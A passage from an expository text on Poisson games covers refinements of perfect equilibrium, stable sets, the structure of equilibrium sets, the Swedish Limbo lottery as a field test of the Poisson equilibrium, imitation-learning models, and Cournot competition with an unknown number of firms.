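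The curvature of payoffs also changes how to check for dominated actions. In ordinary games, it is enough to consider cases where the others do not randomise. De Sinopoli and González Pimienta give a one-type Poisson game in which this check misses a dominated action. Two actions, a and b, each give a payoff of 1 if equal positive numbers of other players choose a and b, and a third action always gives 0. If all the others choose the same action, all three actions give 0. The third action does worse only when the others mix a and b.

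Conversely, an action can be undominated without ever being a best response. Suppose action c always yields 4 in a Poisson game where the expected number of players is one. Action a yields 5e, or about 13.6, if anyone else chooses c, or if nobody chooses c and exactly one other player chooses a. Action b yields the same payoff under the same conditions, with b in place of a.

If the others all choose a, then a yields 5 on average and b yields 0. If they all choose b, the payoffs are reversed. A mixture of a and b would have to use each of them at least four-fifths of the time to match c in both cases, which is impossible, so no mixture dominates c. But if the others choose a and b equally often, both yield 4.12, and against any other strategy at least one of them yields more, so c is never a best response. In an ordinary two-player game, by contrast, every undominated action is a best response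 to some strategy that uses all of the other player's actions.

The examples in which a dominated action survives depend on exact payoffs. If the safe action's payoff were slightly higher than e⁻², the gamble would always be worse and the mixed equilibrium would disappear. If the payoff were slightly lower, the gamble would sometimes be better, so the gamble would no longer be dominated. Most payoffs therefore don't cause this problem, but a definition meant for all Poisson games must also work for the exceptions.

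### Stricter tests

Game theorists have proposed several stricter versions of perfect equilibrium. De Sinopoli and González Pimienta tried two of them and a test of their own, and found that none guarantees both that an equilibrium exists and that it avoids dominated actions.

A second example shows how pure strategies can also survive. There are two types of player, the expected number of each is one, and everyone chooses left or right. For type 1, right gives a safe payoff of e⁻¹, or about 0.368, while left gives 1 if exactly one other player chooses right. For type 2, left gives the safe payoff of 0.368, while right gives 1 if exactly one other player chooses left.

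If λ others are expected to choose right, the probability that exactly one does so is λe^(−λ). This is highest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.368, so the safe action dominates the gamble for type 1, and the same holds for type 2. But if both types gamble, one player is expected on each side, and the gambles have the same expected payoff as the safe actions. If both types make mistakes equally often, the mistakes cancel out and the expected number on each side remains 1, so the equilibrium is perfect.

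Proper equilibrium, which Myerson introduced in 1978, requires players to make worse mistakes much less often than less harmful ones. It does not exclude this equilibrium, because a player with only two actions has only one possible mistake. It can help in games with more actions. In one four-action example, it rules out a dominated action that would survive only if players mistakenly chose the worse of two bad actions at least as often as the other.

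Strict perfection, which Akira Okada proposed in 1981, requires an equilibrium to survive every pattern of small mistakes instead of just one. It excludes neither example. In the first, players can still mix half and half whatever the minimum probabilities are. In the second, if one type makes fewer mistakes than the other, its members can restore the balance by deliberately choosing their safe action slightly more often, without lowering their expected payoff.

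Some games also have no strictly perfect equilibrium. Suppose that action a gives a player a payoff of 1 plus the number of others who choose c, b gives 1 plus the number who choose d, and c and d give nothing. Everyone should choose a if players choose c by mistake more often than d, and b if they choose d by mistake more often, so no equilibrium is robust to both patterns of mistakes. According to *Group size as selection device*, Bouton and Gratton nevertheless used strict perfection in 2015 to deal with multiple equilibria in runoff elections.

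One could instead require a strategy to remain a perfect equilibrium when the expected number of players, n, changes slightly. This would exclude the first example. When everyone gambles with probability 1/2, the gamble yields n²e⁻ⁿ/4, which is highest at n = 2. At n = 1.9 or n = 2.1 it yields 0.1350, just below the safe payoff of 0.1353, so players would stop gambling.

But this test can exclude every equilibrium of a game. Suppose action a gives a payoff equal to the number of others who choose b, and action b gives twice the number of others who choose a, or 1 if nobody else is playing. Setting the expected payoffs equal gives a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses a with probability (1 − e⁻ⁿ/n)/3. This probability is 0.311 when the expected number of players, n, is 2 and 0.328 when it is 3. Since it changes with n, no strategy is an equilibrium over a range of values of n,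 although nothing seems wrong with an equilibrium that shifts a little when n does.

A weaker test would allow such shifts and require only that games with a slightly different n have a perfect equilibrium nearby. But this test would again admit equilibria that use dominated actions. In a third example, the expected number of players is six, with four of type 1 and two of type 2. Type 1 players get nothing whatever they do. Type 2 players can take a safe payoff of e⁻² or choose a gamble that pays 1 if exactly one other player chooses c and exactly one chooses d. They lose 1 if they choose c or d themselves.

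If type 1 players choose each of the four actions with probability 0.25, the expected number choosing c is 1, and the same is true of d. The gamble then wins with probability e⁻², so type 2 players are willing to take it, even though the safe action dominates it. If n rises to 6.6, the expected number of type 1 players is 4.4. They can keep the expected numbers choosing c and d at 1 by lowering the probability of each to 0.227, and type 2 players continue to gamble.

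### Undominated perfect equilibrium

Replacing perfect equilibrium with the requirement that players avoid dominated actions would still allow some equilibria that are implausible for the same reason that led Selten to consider mistakes.

In an example by De Sinopoli and González Pimienta, the expected number of players is 10, and each is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. Players choose a, b or c. A type 1 player who chooses a gets a payoff equal to the number of others who choose a or b. Choosing b gives the absolute difference between that number and the number of others who choose c, and choosing c gives 0. A type 2 player who chooses a gets the number of others who choose a, and any other choice gives 0. The payoffs have no upper limit, but a sufficiently high cap would not affect the argument.

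If type 2 players choose a and type 1 players choose any mixture of a and b, nobody chooses c. Actions a and b then give type 1 players the same payoff, so all of these mixtures are equilibria. Action b is undominated because it would give 10 on average if everyone else chose c, while a would give nothing. But if only 1 per cent of the others choose c by mistake, a gives 9.9 on average and b about 9.8. Action b is better only if a very large number of players unexpectedly choose c, so choosing it is a strange way to guard against mistakes. The only perfect equilibrium is for everyone to choose a.

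De Sinopoli and González Pimienta therefore combine the two requirements. An undominated perfect equilibrium is the limit of undominated equilibria of perturbed games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. In the game with a safe payoff of e⁻², the only such equilibrium is the one in which everyone plays safe.

They prove that every Poisson game has such an equilibrium. The usual fixed-point argument fails if one only restricts players to undominated actions, because a mixture of two undominated actions can be dominated. For example, suppose two players are expected. If at least as many others choose a as b, then a pays 10 and b pays 0. Otherwise b pays 10 and a pays 0. A third action always pays 6. Neither a nor b is dominated, because a pays 10 if the others all choose a, and b pays 8.65 on average if they all choose b. But a player who tosses a coin between a and b gets 5 on average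 whatever the others do, which is less than 6.

The proof avoids this difficulty by changing the payoffs slightly:

- Whether a mixture is dominated depends only on which actions it uses, because adding further actions to a dominated mixture leaves it dominated. For each type there are therefore finitely many dominated combinations of actions to exclude.
- For each smallest dominated combination, the proof selects a strategy of the others against which any mixture that uses the combination does strictly worse than some alternative that dominates it.
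- Each action's payoff then gets a small bonus, equal to λ times the sum of its expected payoffs against all the selected strategies.
- The changed game has an equilibrium, and no player uses a dominated combination in it. Switching to the alternative would never reduce the original payoff and would strictly increase the bonus.
- As λ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges. By continuity, the limit is an equilibrium of the original game. It uses no action that the equilibria near it leave out, so it too is undominated.

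In the game with a safe payoff of e⁻², the gamble by itself is the only combination that requires a bonus. If the selected strategy is for everyone to play safe, the gamble earns no bonus and the safe action earns λe⁻². The safe action is then strictly better whatever the others do, so everyone chooses it.

By the same argument, every perturbed game has an undominated equilibrium, if an action counts as used only when players choose it with more than the minimum probability. As the minimum probabilities shrink to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges to an undominated perfect equilibrium.

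De Sinopoli and González Pimienta show that an equilibrium meets this definition exactly when it is both perfect and undominated, even though the definition also restricts the equilibria that lead up to the limit. The perturbed equilibria that approach a perfect and undominated equilibrium may play some actions with more than the minimum probability even though the limit does not use them. Raising the minimum for those actions to the probability with which players already choose them changes nobody's behaviour. The only actions played above the minimum are then ones that the limit uses, so the perturbed equilibria are undominated. A modeller can therefore check the two requirements separately.

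### Perturbing average behaviour

Undominated perfect equilibrium adds a second condition to make up for a weakness in the first. De Sinopoli, Meroni and Pimienta (2014), in *Strategic stability in Poisson games*, concluded instead that mistakes in players' strategies are the wrong kind of perturbation for these games, so their theory perturbs average behaviour.

A small fixed shift in average behaviour would not be enough. If an outside influence raised the share of gamblers by one percentage point, players could gamble slightly less often and return it to 1/2. But they cannot offset a small chance that average behaviour will differ considerably from what their strategies imply.

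Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the probability of gambling is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The gamble's expected payoff is then at most 0.1349, because it does worse than the safe action at nearly all values in that range. The safe action still yields 0.1353, so it is the only best response, and everyone chooses it. The bonus in the 2009 existence proof has a similar effect, since it makes players give some weight to strategies that the others are not using.

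Some mixed equilibria survive this kind of perturbation. In the gambling example, the two payoffs touch at one point, so a slight fall in the gamble's payoff separates them completely. In most mixed equilibria the payoffs cross, and a slight change only moves the crossing point. *Group size as selection device* mentions a coordination game in which players can always offset the perturbation by adjusting how they randomise.

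De Sinopoli, Meroni and Pimienta use these perturbations to define stable sets of equilibria, following an approach Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens developed for ordinary games in 1986. A set of equilibria passes the test if every game produced by a small perturbation of average behaviour has an equilibrium close to the set. A set is stable if it passes this test and contains no smaller set that does.

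A game in which the payoff to action a rises when others choose c, and the payoff to b rises when others choose d, shows why the theory uses sets of equilibria. If unexpected behaviour favours c, everyone should choose a, and if it favours d, everyone should choose b. Neither of these equilibria survives both perturbations, but together they form a stable set.

De Sinopoli and colleagues prove that every Poisson game has a stable set and that the equilibria in stable sets use no dominated actions. Two further properties concern removing actions that players have no good reason to choose.

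Stable sets are robust to the repeated deletion of dominated strategies, in the sense that a stable set of the original game contains a stable set of the game that remains after each deletion. Suppose the going-out game also includes delivery drivers. A driver who works earns 1 if anyone stays at home and loses 1 if nobody does, while a driver who takes the evening off gets 0. Working is not dominated at first, because people might stay at home. Once the modeller deletes staying at home, which is dominated, working always loses 1, so it is dominated in the smaller game.

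The same holds after deleting an inferior reply, an action that is not a best response to any equilibrium in the set. The set's stability therefore does not depend on players fearing that others might choose actions that are suboptimal in every equilibrium in the set.

These guarantees do little to determine which candidate wins in many plurality elections. An equilibrium is strict if every player would do worse by choosing any other action. A strict equilibrium survives all sufficiently small perturbations, so it is a stable set by itself. Stability therefore allows even the equilibrium in which everyone ranks C first but nobody votes for C, because all voters there strictly prefer to vote for their second choice.

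In the Condorcet cycle, the three equilibria with two serious contenders are strict, and so is the one in which everyone votes for their favourite. Fey's objection to equilibria with three serious candidates still applies to that last equilibrium. For any fixed expected number of voters, the equilibrium survives small enough perturbations, but they have to be smaller as the electorate grows.

### The structure of the set of equilibria

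A game's equilibria can be isolated, like the two in the going-out game, or they can form a line, as when players can mix two equally good actions in any proportion. A connected component of the set of equilibria is a connected piece that is not part of a larger connected piece. An isolated equilibrium is a component, and so is a line of equilibria that touches no others.

Meroni and Pimienta (2017) prove in *The structure of Nash equilibria in Poisson games* that the equilibria of every Poisson game form finitely many connected components, at least one of which contains a stable set. In the game with actions a, b, c and d, every mixture of a and b is an equilibrium. The stable set consists of the two ends of this line, pure a and pure b, which belong to the same component.

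For ordinary finite games, the corresponding result follows because expected payoffs are polynomials in the probabilities of the actions. In the working paper of the same title, Meroni and Pimienta (2015) describe the set of all possible payoffs paired with their equilibria. In a finite game, finitely many polynomial inequalities define this set, and such sets have finitely many components.

Expected payoffs in a Poisson game are sums over infinitely many action profiles and are generally not polynomials. Continuity alone would not prevent the payoff curves of two actions from crossing infinitely often, with the crossings accumulating at some point.

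The case of one type and two actions shows why this does not happen. Let p be the probability of the first action and D(p) the difference between the two expected payoffs. If players use both actions in equilibrium, D(p) must be zero. Because payoffs are bounded, D is a power series (a sum of multiples of 1, p, p² and so on) that converges for every p.

If D were zero at infinitely many values of p between 0 and 1, these values would accumulate around at least one point. A convergent power series can have zeros that accumulate in this way only if it is zero everywhere. So either there are finitely many equilibria, or the two actions always give the same payoff, in which case every strategy is an equilibrium and the equilibria form a single component.

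Games with more types and actions need more advanced mathematics, because equilibria can form lines, surfaces or more complicated shapes. Meroni and Pimienta's working paper shows that the sets of equilibria in Poisson games are globally subanalytic, a class that satisfies the same basic axioms as the sets defined by polynomial inequalities. Many results about finite games rely only on these axioms and therefore carry over to Poisson games.

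A game whose equilibria form finitely many components can still have infinitely many equilibria, because a single component can be a line of them. Meroni and Pimienta show that in several kinds of Poisson game the number of equilibria is generically finite, meaning that it is finite for all payoffs except a set that randomly drawn payoffs would fall into with probability zero. One exception is a game in which no voter cares who wins, since every strategy is then an equilibrium.

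Elections need their own proof because a result that holds for almost all possible payoffs might still fail for them. The payoffs in an election cannot all vary separately. In a three-candidate election, a voter's payoffs usually consist of three numbers, one for each possible winner, so changing the value of a victory for A changes the payoff in every action profile in which A wins.

Meroni and Pimienta prove generic finiteness for plurality and negative plurality elections, for approval voting with at most three candidates, and for coordination games.

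## A Swedish lottery as a test of the Poisson equilibrium (2011)

Equilibrium theory is hard to test in games with many equilibria, because its defenders can explain an unexpected result by saying that people played a different one. In the lowest unique positive integer game, each player picks a whole number, and the lowest number that exactly one player has picked wins a prize. If four players pick 1, 1, 2 and 5, the player who picked 2 wins. With a Poisson number of players, this game has exactly one equilibrium.

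In early 2007, Swedes placed an average of 53,783 bets a day in a state lottery based on this game. In *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011), Robert Östling, Joseph Tao-yi Wang, Eileen Chou and Colin Camerer compared 49 days of these bets with the Poisson equilibrium. They also ran a smaller version of the game in the laboratory.

The game also suits a test better than elections do, because researchers can't observe how much voters care about the result or how burdensome they find voting. When there is only one prize, anyone who wants it should pick the number most likely to win, however much they value the prize and however they feel about risk.

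### A known number of players

Suppose that exactly three people play and can choose 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities p(1), p(2) and p(3). A player who picks 1 wins if neither of the others does. One who picks 2 wins if the others both pick 1 or both pick 3, and one who picks 3 wins if the others both pick 1 or both pick 2. The chances of winning are therefore:

- with 1, (1 − p(1))²
- with 2, p(1)² + p(3)²
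- with 3, p(1)² + p(2)²

In a symmetric mixed equilibrium all three are equal, so p(2) = p(3) and p(1)² = ¾(1 − p(1))². The solution is p(1) ≈ 0.464 and p(2) = p(3) ≈ 0.268.

Each player then wins with probability 0.287, a value that also appears in *Equilibrium solution to the lowest unique positive integer game* (2010). If all three picked each number equally often, each would win slightly more often, with probability 0.296. But a player who chose 1 would then win with probability 0.444, so everyone would want to switch to it.

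In the *Online Appendix for “Testing Game Theory in the Field”*, Östling, Wang and colleagues also count 18 equilibria without randomisation in the three-player game. In one of them, two players pick 1 and the third wins by picking 2. These equilibria require players to know who will pick which number, which they cannot know in a Poisson game.

The calculation quickly gets harder as the number of players grows. The chance that 10 wins depends on how many people pick each number from 1 to 9, and these counts depend on one another when the total number of players is known. Twenty-six other players can distribute themselves over 99 numbers in more than 10²⁶ ways. Östling and colleagues solved the equations directly for up to eight players. For 27 players, they used a faster method that goes through the numbers in order and tracks only how many players have not yet made their choice.

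### The Poisson equilibrium

Let the number of players be Poisson with mean n, and let p(k) be the probability that a player picks k. A player who picks k wins if nobody else picks k and no lower number is picked by exactly one player.

By environmental equivalence, the number of other players who pick k is Poisson with mean np(k), so the chance that there are none is e^(−np(k)). The chance that exactly one other player picks a lower number i is np(i)e^(−np(i)). Because of independent actions, these probabilities can simply be multiplied:

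Pr(k wins for a player who picks it) = e^(−np(k)) × the product over all i below k of [1 − np(i)e^(−np(i))]

In equilibrium, k and k + 1 must have the same chance of winning. The factors for all numbers below k cancel, leaving

e^(−np(k+1)) × [1 − np(k)e^(−np(k))] = e^(−np(k))

and therefore

e^(np(k+1)) = e^(np(k)) − np(k)

Each probability determines the next, which is smaller. If p(1) were higher, all the later probabilities would be higher too and the total would exceed 1, so there is only one equilibrium.

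If there is no highest number, p(1) has a simple formula. The equation can be rearranged as np(k) = e^(np(k)) − e^(np(k+1)). When both sides are added up over all k, the left side is n and nearly everything on the right cancels, leaving e^(np(1)) − 1. So

np(1) = ln(n + 1)

and every number wins with probability 1/(n + 1) for a player who picks it.

*Equilibrium strategy and population-size effects in lowest unique bid auctions* (2011) uses the same formula for a related auction. Removing everyone who picked 1 leaves the same game with n − ln(n + 1) expected players. This works because the number of people who picked 1 is independent of how many picked any other number.

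With three expected players, an average of ln 4 = 1.386 pick 1, so p(1) = 1.386/3 = 0.462. The expected number who pick 2 is ln(4 − 1.386) = 0.961, so p(2) = 0.320. The probabilities p(3), p(4) and p(5) are 0.168, 0.047 and 0.003. Each player wins with probability 1/4, and the probability that no number is picked exactly once is also 1/4.

Östling and colleagues compare games with a known and a Poisson number of players when the highest allowed number equals the known or expected number of players:

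| Number picked | Exactly 3 players | Poisson, mean 3 | Exactly 8 players | Poisson, mean 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.477 | 0.271 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 0.251 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.268 | 0.185 | 0.218 | 0.198 |
| 4 | | | 0.157 | 0.149 |
| 5 | | | 0.082 | 0.093 |
| 6 | | | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| 7 | | | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 8 | | | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two equilibria are already close with eight players, and with 27 they are practically indistinguishable.

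The method also works for lowest unique bid auctions, in which the winner pays their bid. Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2015), in *Lowest Unique Bid Auctions with Population Uncertainty*, show that for risk-neutral bidders, the right-hand side of the recursion is multiplied by (V − k − 1)/(V − k), where V is the value of the object. This makes higher bids less common than in the lottery, but the difference disappears when V is very large. They also prove that the auction has only one equilibrium when the number of bidders is Poisson, which nobody had shown for a known number of bidders.

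### Forty-nine days of Limbo

The Swedish state gambling company, Svenska Spel, launched the lottery under the name Limbo on 29 January 2007. Stefan Molin, who worked there, had invented it in 2001 after taking a course in game theory. Players could bet on any number from 1 to 99,999. A bet cost 10 kronor, about one euro, and each person could place up to six a day. The winner received at least 100,000 kronor.

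In the equilibrium with 53,783 expected bets, the number 1 receives about 11 bets on average, 2,000 receives about 10 and 5,000 about 8. The average then falls steeply, and practically nobody bets above 5,518. Probably no player could have worked this out.

Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2018), in *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games*, give weekly figures for the same data. The last column of the table shows the overlap between the observed distribution of bets and the equilibrium distribution. Even if everyone played the equilibrium strategy, the overlap would be only about 0.87 because of chance.

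| Week | Bets per day | Average number | Median number | Average winning number | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57,017 | 4,512 | 1,203 | 1,159 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 54,955 | 2,963 | 1,552 | 1,906 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 52,552 | 2,479 | 1,669 | 2,212 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 50,471 | 2,294 | 1,604 | 1,818 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 57,997 | 2,396 | 1,699 | 2,720 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 55,583 | 2,718 | 2,057 | 2,867 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 47,907 | 2,484 | 1,936 | 1,982 | 0.73 |
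| Equilibrium | 53,783 | 2,595 | 2,542 | 2,595 | 0.87 |

In the first week, people placed too many bets on very low and very high numbers, and too few on those between about 2,000 and 5,000. This gap gradually filled. The average bet was close to the equilibrium value by the third week, but the median was still too low at the end. Even for the last week, Östling and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that people were playing the equilibrium.

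Some deviations from the equilibrium were unrelated to strategy. Numbers that could be recent years, especially between 1900 and 2000, stayed popular throughout. On one day players placed 85 bets on 1234, compared with the equilibrium prediction of about 11.

The lottery also differed from the theoretical game in several ways. It gave smaller prizes for coming close to the winning number, some players let a computer pick for them, a person with six bets would not place them independently, and some players worked together. The Local's *Game stopped after cheat allegations* reported that Svenska Spel closed Limbo because a newspaper had discovered organised groups that could guarantee themselves up to 90,000 kronor at a time.

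Such groups were a serious threat to the game. Placing one bet on every number from 1 to 5,518 would cost 55,180 kronor. No other player could then have the only bet on any of these numbers, so the group would win the first prize whenever at least one of them had no other bets. In a Poisson game, nobody can arrange this because people choose independently.

### A random number of players in the laboratory

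The laboratory experiment followed the theory more closely. Östling and colleagues ran four sessions at the University of California, Los Angeles, each with 49 rounds. Players chose one number from 1 to 99, and the winner of each round received $7. After each round, they learned only which number had won and whether they had won.

A computer selected who would take part in each round, so the number of participants was random, with an average of 26.9. Subjects who were not selected also entered a number, so nobody could count the participants by watching the room. In one session, the number of participants followed a Poisson distribution, and the instructions included a diagram of it. In the other three, subjects knew the average but not the distribution.

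Because of a technical error, the variance of the number of participants in those three sessions was only 7.2 to 8.6, instead of the 26.9 that a Poisson distribution requires. By the size-biased rule, a selected player should then have expected about 26.2 others instead of 26.9. The error probably had little effect, because this difference is small and the subjects didn't know the distribution.

Play approached the equilibrium quickly. The average choice was 8.56 in the first seven rounds and between 5.2 and 5.9 in each later block of seven, compared with 5.22 in equilibrium. The overlap with the equilibrium distribution rose from 0.63 in the first block to 0.73 in the last, close to the value of about 0.74 that exact equilibrium play would give.

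Individual players varied their numbers less than the equilibrium strategy predicts, using 9.65 different numbers on average in the rounds for which they were selected, against an expected 10.9. Many said they had stuck with one number for part of the session. No reported strategy or personal characteristic clearly predicted how much a player won, which fits an equilibrium where every number in use is equally likely to win.

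### How much participation varied

The main weakness of the field test is that daily participation varied far more than a Poisson distribution implies. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 53,783 has a standard deviation of 232, so the number of bets should lie between 53,300 and 54,250 on about 95 per cent of days. The weekly averages ranged from 47,907 to 57,997, and the lowest daily figure was 38,933, 64 Poisson standard deviations below the mean.

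Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2014), in *Learning by Imitation in Games*, acknowledge that the variance is too large for the Poisson assumption. They say this and the other differences between Limbo and the theoretical game are an important reason to study the laboratory data as well.

They defend the Poisson equilibrium as an approximation to the equilibrium with a known number of players. In the 2018 version of the paper, they simulated about 750 million draws in which exactly 53,783 people played the Poisson strategy. The numbers won almost exactly as often as in the Poisson equilibrium. This makes it very likely that the strategy would also be close to an equilibrium if everyone knew the number of players.

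But that comparison fixes the number of bets, whereas the real number varied more than a Poisson distribution predicts. If everyone knew that only 38,933 bets were coming, the equilibrium would stop at around 4,100 instead of 5,518. Players had some information of this kind, since betting was lighter on Sundays and Mondays, and the lottery's website showed how many bets had come in so far that day.

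The excess variance would only slightly change a player's estimate of the total number of bets. If the standard deviation were 5,000, over 20 times the Poisson value, a player should expect about 460 more bets than an outside observer would, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

It also does not explain the main way in which bets deviated from the prediction. For each week, Östling and colleagues calculated the expected number of players that would make the Poisson equilibrium fit best. This number rose from 22,319 in the first week to 41,549 in the last. People therefore bet as if they faced far fewer rivals than they did, and for most weeks the best-fitting number was below even the lowest daily figure. With this adjustment, a statistical test no longer rejected the equilibrium in the last two weeks, although the test grouped the numbers into blocks of 500.

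The lottery tests whether play approaches the equilibrium, which the Poisson distribution makes possible to calculate. It cannot show whether people reason about a random number of rivals, because the equilibrium with a known number of players is so similar.

### Limited reasoning

Östling and colleagues explain some of the deviations with a cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer had helped to develop. In this model, some players choose at random. Others think one step ahead and respond to the random players, while those who think further ahead respond to a mixture of players who think fewer steps ahead. The number of steps a player thinks ahead also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean τ, which is separate from the distribution of the number of players.

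The model accounts for the many low bets in the first week. If 53,783 bets were spread at random over 99,999 numbers, there would be about one bet for every two numbers, and a low number would have a good chance of being unique. People who think one step ahead therefore choose very low numbers. Too many of them do so, and those who think further ahead choose numbers in the middle range instead.

The model's second parameter measures how reliably people pick the better numbers. With both parameters fitted to the data, τ rises from 1.8 in the first week to 6.1 in the last. When bets are averaged over each week, the model's overlap with the data is 63 per cent in the first week and 82 per cent in the last, compared with 49 and 76 per cent for the equilibrium.

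Östling and colleagues warn that this comparison is likely to be unfair, because they estimated the model's parameters from the same data, while the equilibrium has no parameters to adjust. In the laboratory, the model also fits better than the equilibrium in each of the seven blocks of seven rounds, but if τ is fixed at 1.5, the equilibrium fits better in one block. Letting τ rise from week to week describes the movement towards equilibrium but doesn't explain how people learned.

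### Copying the winning numbers

In *Learning by similarity-weighted imitation in winner-takes-all games* (2020), Mohlin, Östling and Wang proposed an explanation of how the players learned. They start by noting that hardly anyone could learn from their own success. In equilibrium, a person who placed six bets on each of the 49 days would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance of ever winning the first prize. Learning in models where people repeat what has worked for them is therefore much too slow to explain how the players learned.

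People could also respond to the whole distribution of past choices, but laboratory players never saw it. Lottery players could get the full data only as raw files, which few are likely to have read, whereas the winning numbers were on television, on the website and on posters in shops.

In the imitation model, each number has a weight, and players choose a number with probability proportional to its weight. After each draw, the winning number gains the most weight. Nearby numbers gain less the further they are from the winner, and the gain falls to zero at the edge of a window around it. The total weight grows with every draw, so new winners change behaviour less and less.

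Copying winners can lead to equilibrium because, in the Poisson game, the chance that some player wins with k equals the expected number of players who pick k multiplied by the chance that each of them wins. In equilibrium, each player's chance of winning is the same for all numbers, so the numbers win in proportion to how often players choose them. Conversely, if all numbers are in use and win in this proportion, each gives a player the same chance of winning, so play is in equilibrium.

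In the 2014 version, Mohlin and colleagues analyse a simpler form of the model in which every number gains a tiny amount of weight and only the winning number gains more. They prove that if play settles on a fixed strategy, that strategy is almost certainly very close to the equilibrium. They do not prove that play must settle, but in simulations from 100 random starting points it ended close to the equilibrium each time.

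The laboratory data show some direct signs of imitation. When the winning number rose by 10 from one round to the next, players' next choices rose by about 1.5 on average. But this effect explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in individual choices.

Mohlin and colleagues measure the fit of the full model by the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed frequencies, where a lower figure is better:

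| Data | Imitation | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 49 days | 0.0044 | 0.0107 |
| Laboratory, first 7 rounds | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Laboratory, all 49 rounds | 8.76 | 8.79 |

The best-fitting window extends almost 2,000 numbers to either side of the winner in the lottery, but only four in the laboratory. Part of the model's advantage comes from starting with the choices people made in the first round. If it starts with all numbers equally likely, its figure for the lottery rises to 0.0083, which is still better than the equilibrium's. Its figure for the first seven laboratory rounds rises to 1.57, which is slightly worse than the equilibrium's.

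Mohlin and colleagues had designed the model after seeing the lottery data, so they tested it on three new games in Taipei in 2014, each with a known number of players. They kept the window from the first 20 rounds of the earlier laboratory game. In a game where the unique number closest to 50 wins, the model fitted slightly better than the equilibrium (2.57 against 2.96). It fitted about as well in a game where the second-lowest unique number wins, which has no symmetric mixed equilibrium for comparison.

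The third game was a beauty contest, won by the player whose number was closest to 5 plus 0.3 times the median choice. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses 7, and 95 per cent of players did so by the tenth round. With the window from the earlier laboratory game, the imitation model kept spreading choices over neighbouring numbers and did much worse than the equilibrium (31.16 against 9.23, where lower is better). A version that reinforced only the winning number did better than both, at 5.54.

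## Firms that do not know how many competitors they have (2023)

In the Swedish lottery, the equilibrium is almost the same whether or not players know how many others are betting, but this is not true of every market. *Poisson–Cournot games* (De Sinopoli, Künstler and colleagues, 2022; in the April 2023 issue of *Economic Theory*) shows that firms may produce more than twice as much when they are unsure how many rivals they have. The model is meant for new or unregulated industries, online markets and global ones, where a firm may know its local competitors but not all the others.

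### Cournot competition

In the model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. Their total output determines the price. Daughety (2019), in *Cournot Competition*, describes it as the main model for analysing imperfect competition.

Suppose that the price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, and that production costs nothing. The highest price anyone would pay is then 1, and buyers would take a quantity of 1 if the product were free. If a firm's rivals produce R in total, the firm earns (1 − R − q)q from an output of q, and its best choice is

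q = (1 − R) / 2

A firm should produce less when its rivals produce more, so economists call the firms' outputs strategic substitutes. If there are exactly n firms and all choose the same output q, then R is (n − 1)q and the solution is q = 1/(n + 1). A monopolist produces 1/2, two firms produce 1/3 each and five firms produce 1/6 each. Each firm earns 1/(n + 1)². As n grows, total output approaches 1 and the price approaches the production cost of zero, as under perfect competition.

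### More rivals, but limited losses

In a Poisson–Cournot game, the number of firms follows a Poisson distribution with mean n. By environmental equivalence, a firm in the market expects n rivals, one more than it would have if the number of firms were known to be n, which gives it a reason to produce less.

If the price could fall below zero, a firm's expected profit would depend only on the average number of its rivals. Its best output would be (1 − nq)/2, which gives q = 1/(n + 2) in equilibrium. With five expected firms, each would produce 1/7, compared with 1/6 if they knew there were exactly five.

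De Sinopoli and colleagues assume that the price cannot fall below zero. If there are many rivals, the price is zero, and a firm without production costs loses nothing by producing too much. It can therefore choose the output that is best when there are few rivals. Lagerlöf's *Insisting on a Non-Negative Price* (2006) had described the same "boldness effect" among firms that do not know how strong demand is, and suggested that an unknown number of firms could have similar consequences.

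Suppose that the price stays positive as long as a firm has at most m − 1 rivals. The firm then needs to consider only those cases. Let M be the average number of rivals given that there are at most m − 1. In equilibrium,

q = 1 / (M + 2)

When the number of firms is known, the formula for output has the same form, with n − 1 in place of M. Firms therefore produce more when the number is unknown than when it is known whenever M is below n − 1.

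### Five expected firms

With five expected firms, the model has two equilibria. Firms produce 236/1,027 each in one and 37/134 in the other, compared with 1/6 when exactly five firms are known to be in the market:

| | Exactly five firms | Poisson, lower output | Poisson, higher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | 0.167 | 0.230 | 0.276 |
| Firm's probability of a positive price | 1 | 0.265 | 0.125 |
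| Firm's expected profit | 0.0278 | 0.0140 | 0.0095 |
| Expected consumer surplus | 0.347 | 0.397 | 0.430 |
| Expected total surplus | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.477 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus the firms' profits.

In the lower-output equilibrium, the price is positive only if a firm has at most three rivals. The average number of rivals in those cases is 2.35, so each firm produces 1/4.35, or 0.230. In the higher-output equilibrium, the price is positive only if a firm has at most two rivals. The average in those cases is 1.62, which makes the higher output worthwhile.

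A solution of the formula is not always an equilibrium, because a firm might gain from a large change in output. If all firms produced just under 0.2, for example, the price would stay positive with up to four rivals, and the formula would hold. Each firm would expect a profit of 0.0176. But a firm that raised its output to 0.265 would expect 0.0186, even though the price would then stay positive only with up to three rivals. De Sinopoli and colleagues prove that at least one solution is always an equilibrium.

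### How the number of equilibria grows

The pattern for other expected numbers of firms, with no production costs, is:

| Expected firms | Output per firm if the number is known | Output per firm in the Poisson equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.313, 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.293, 0.364 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.230, 0.276 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.157, 0.181, 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 21 equilibria from 0.021 to 0.036 |

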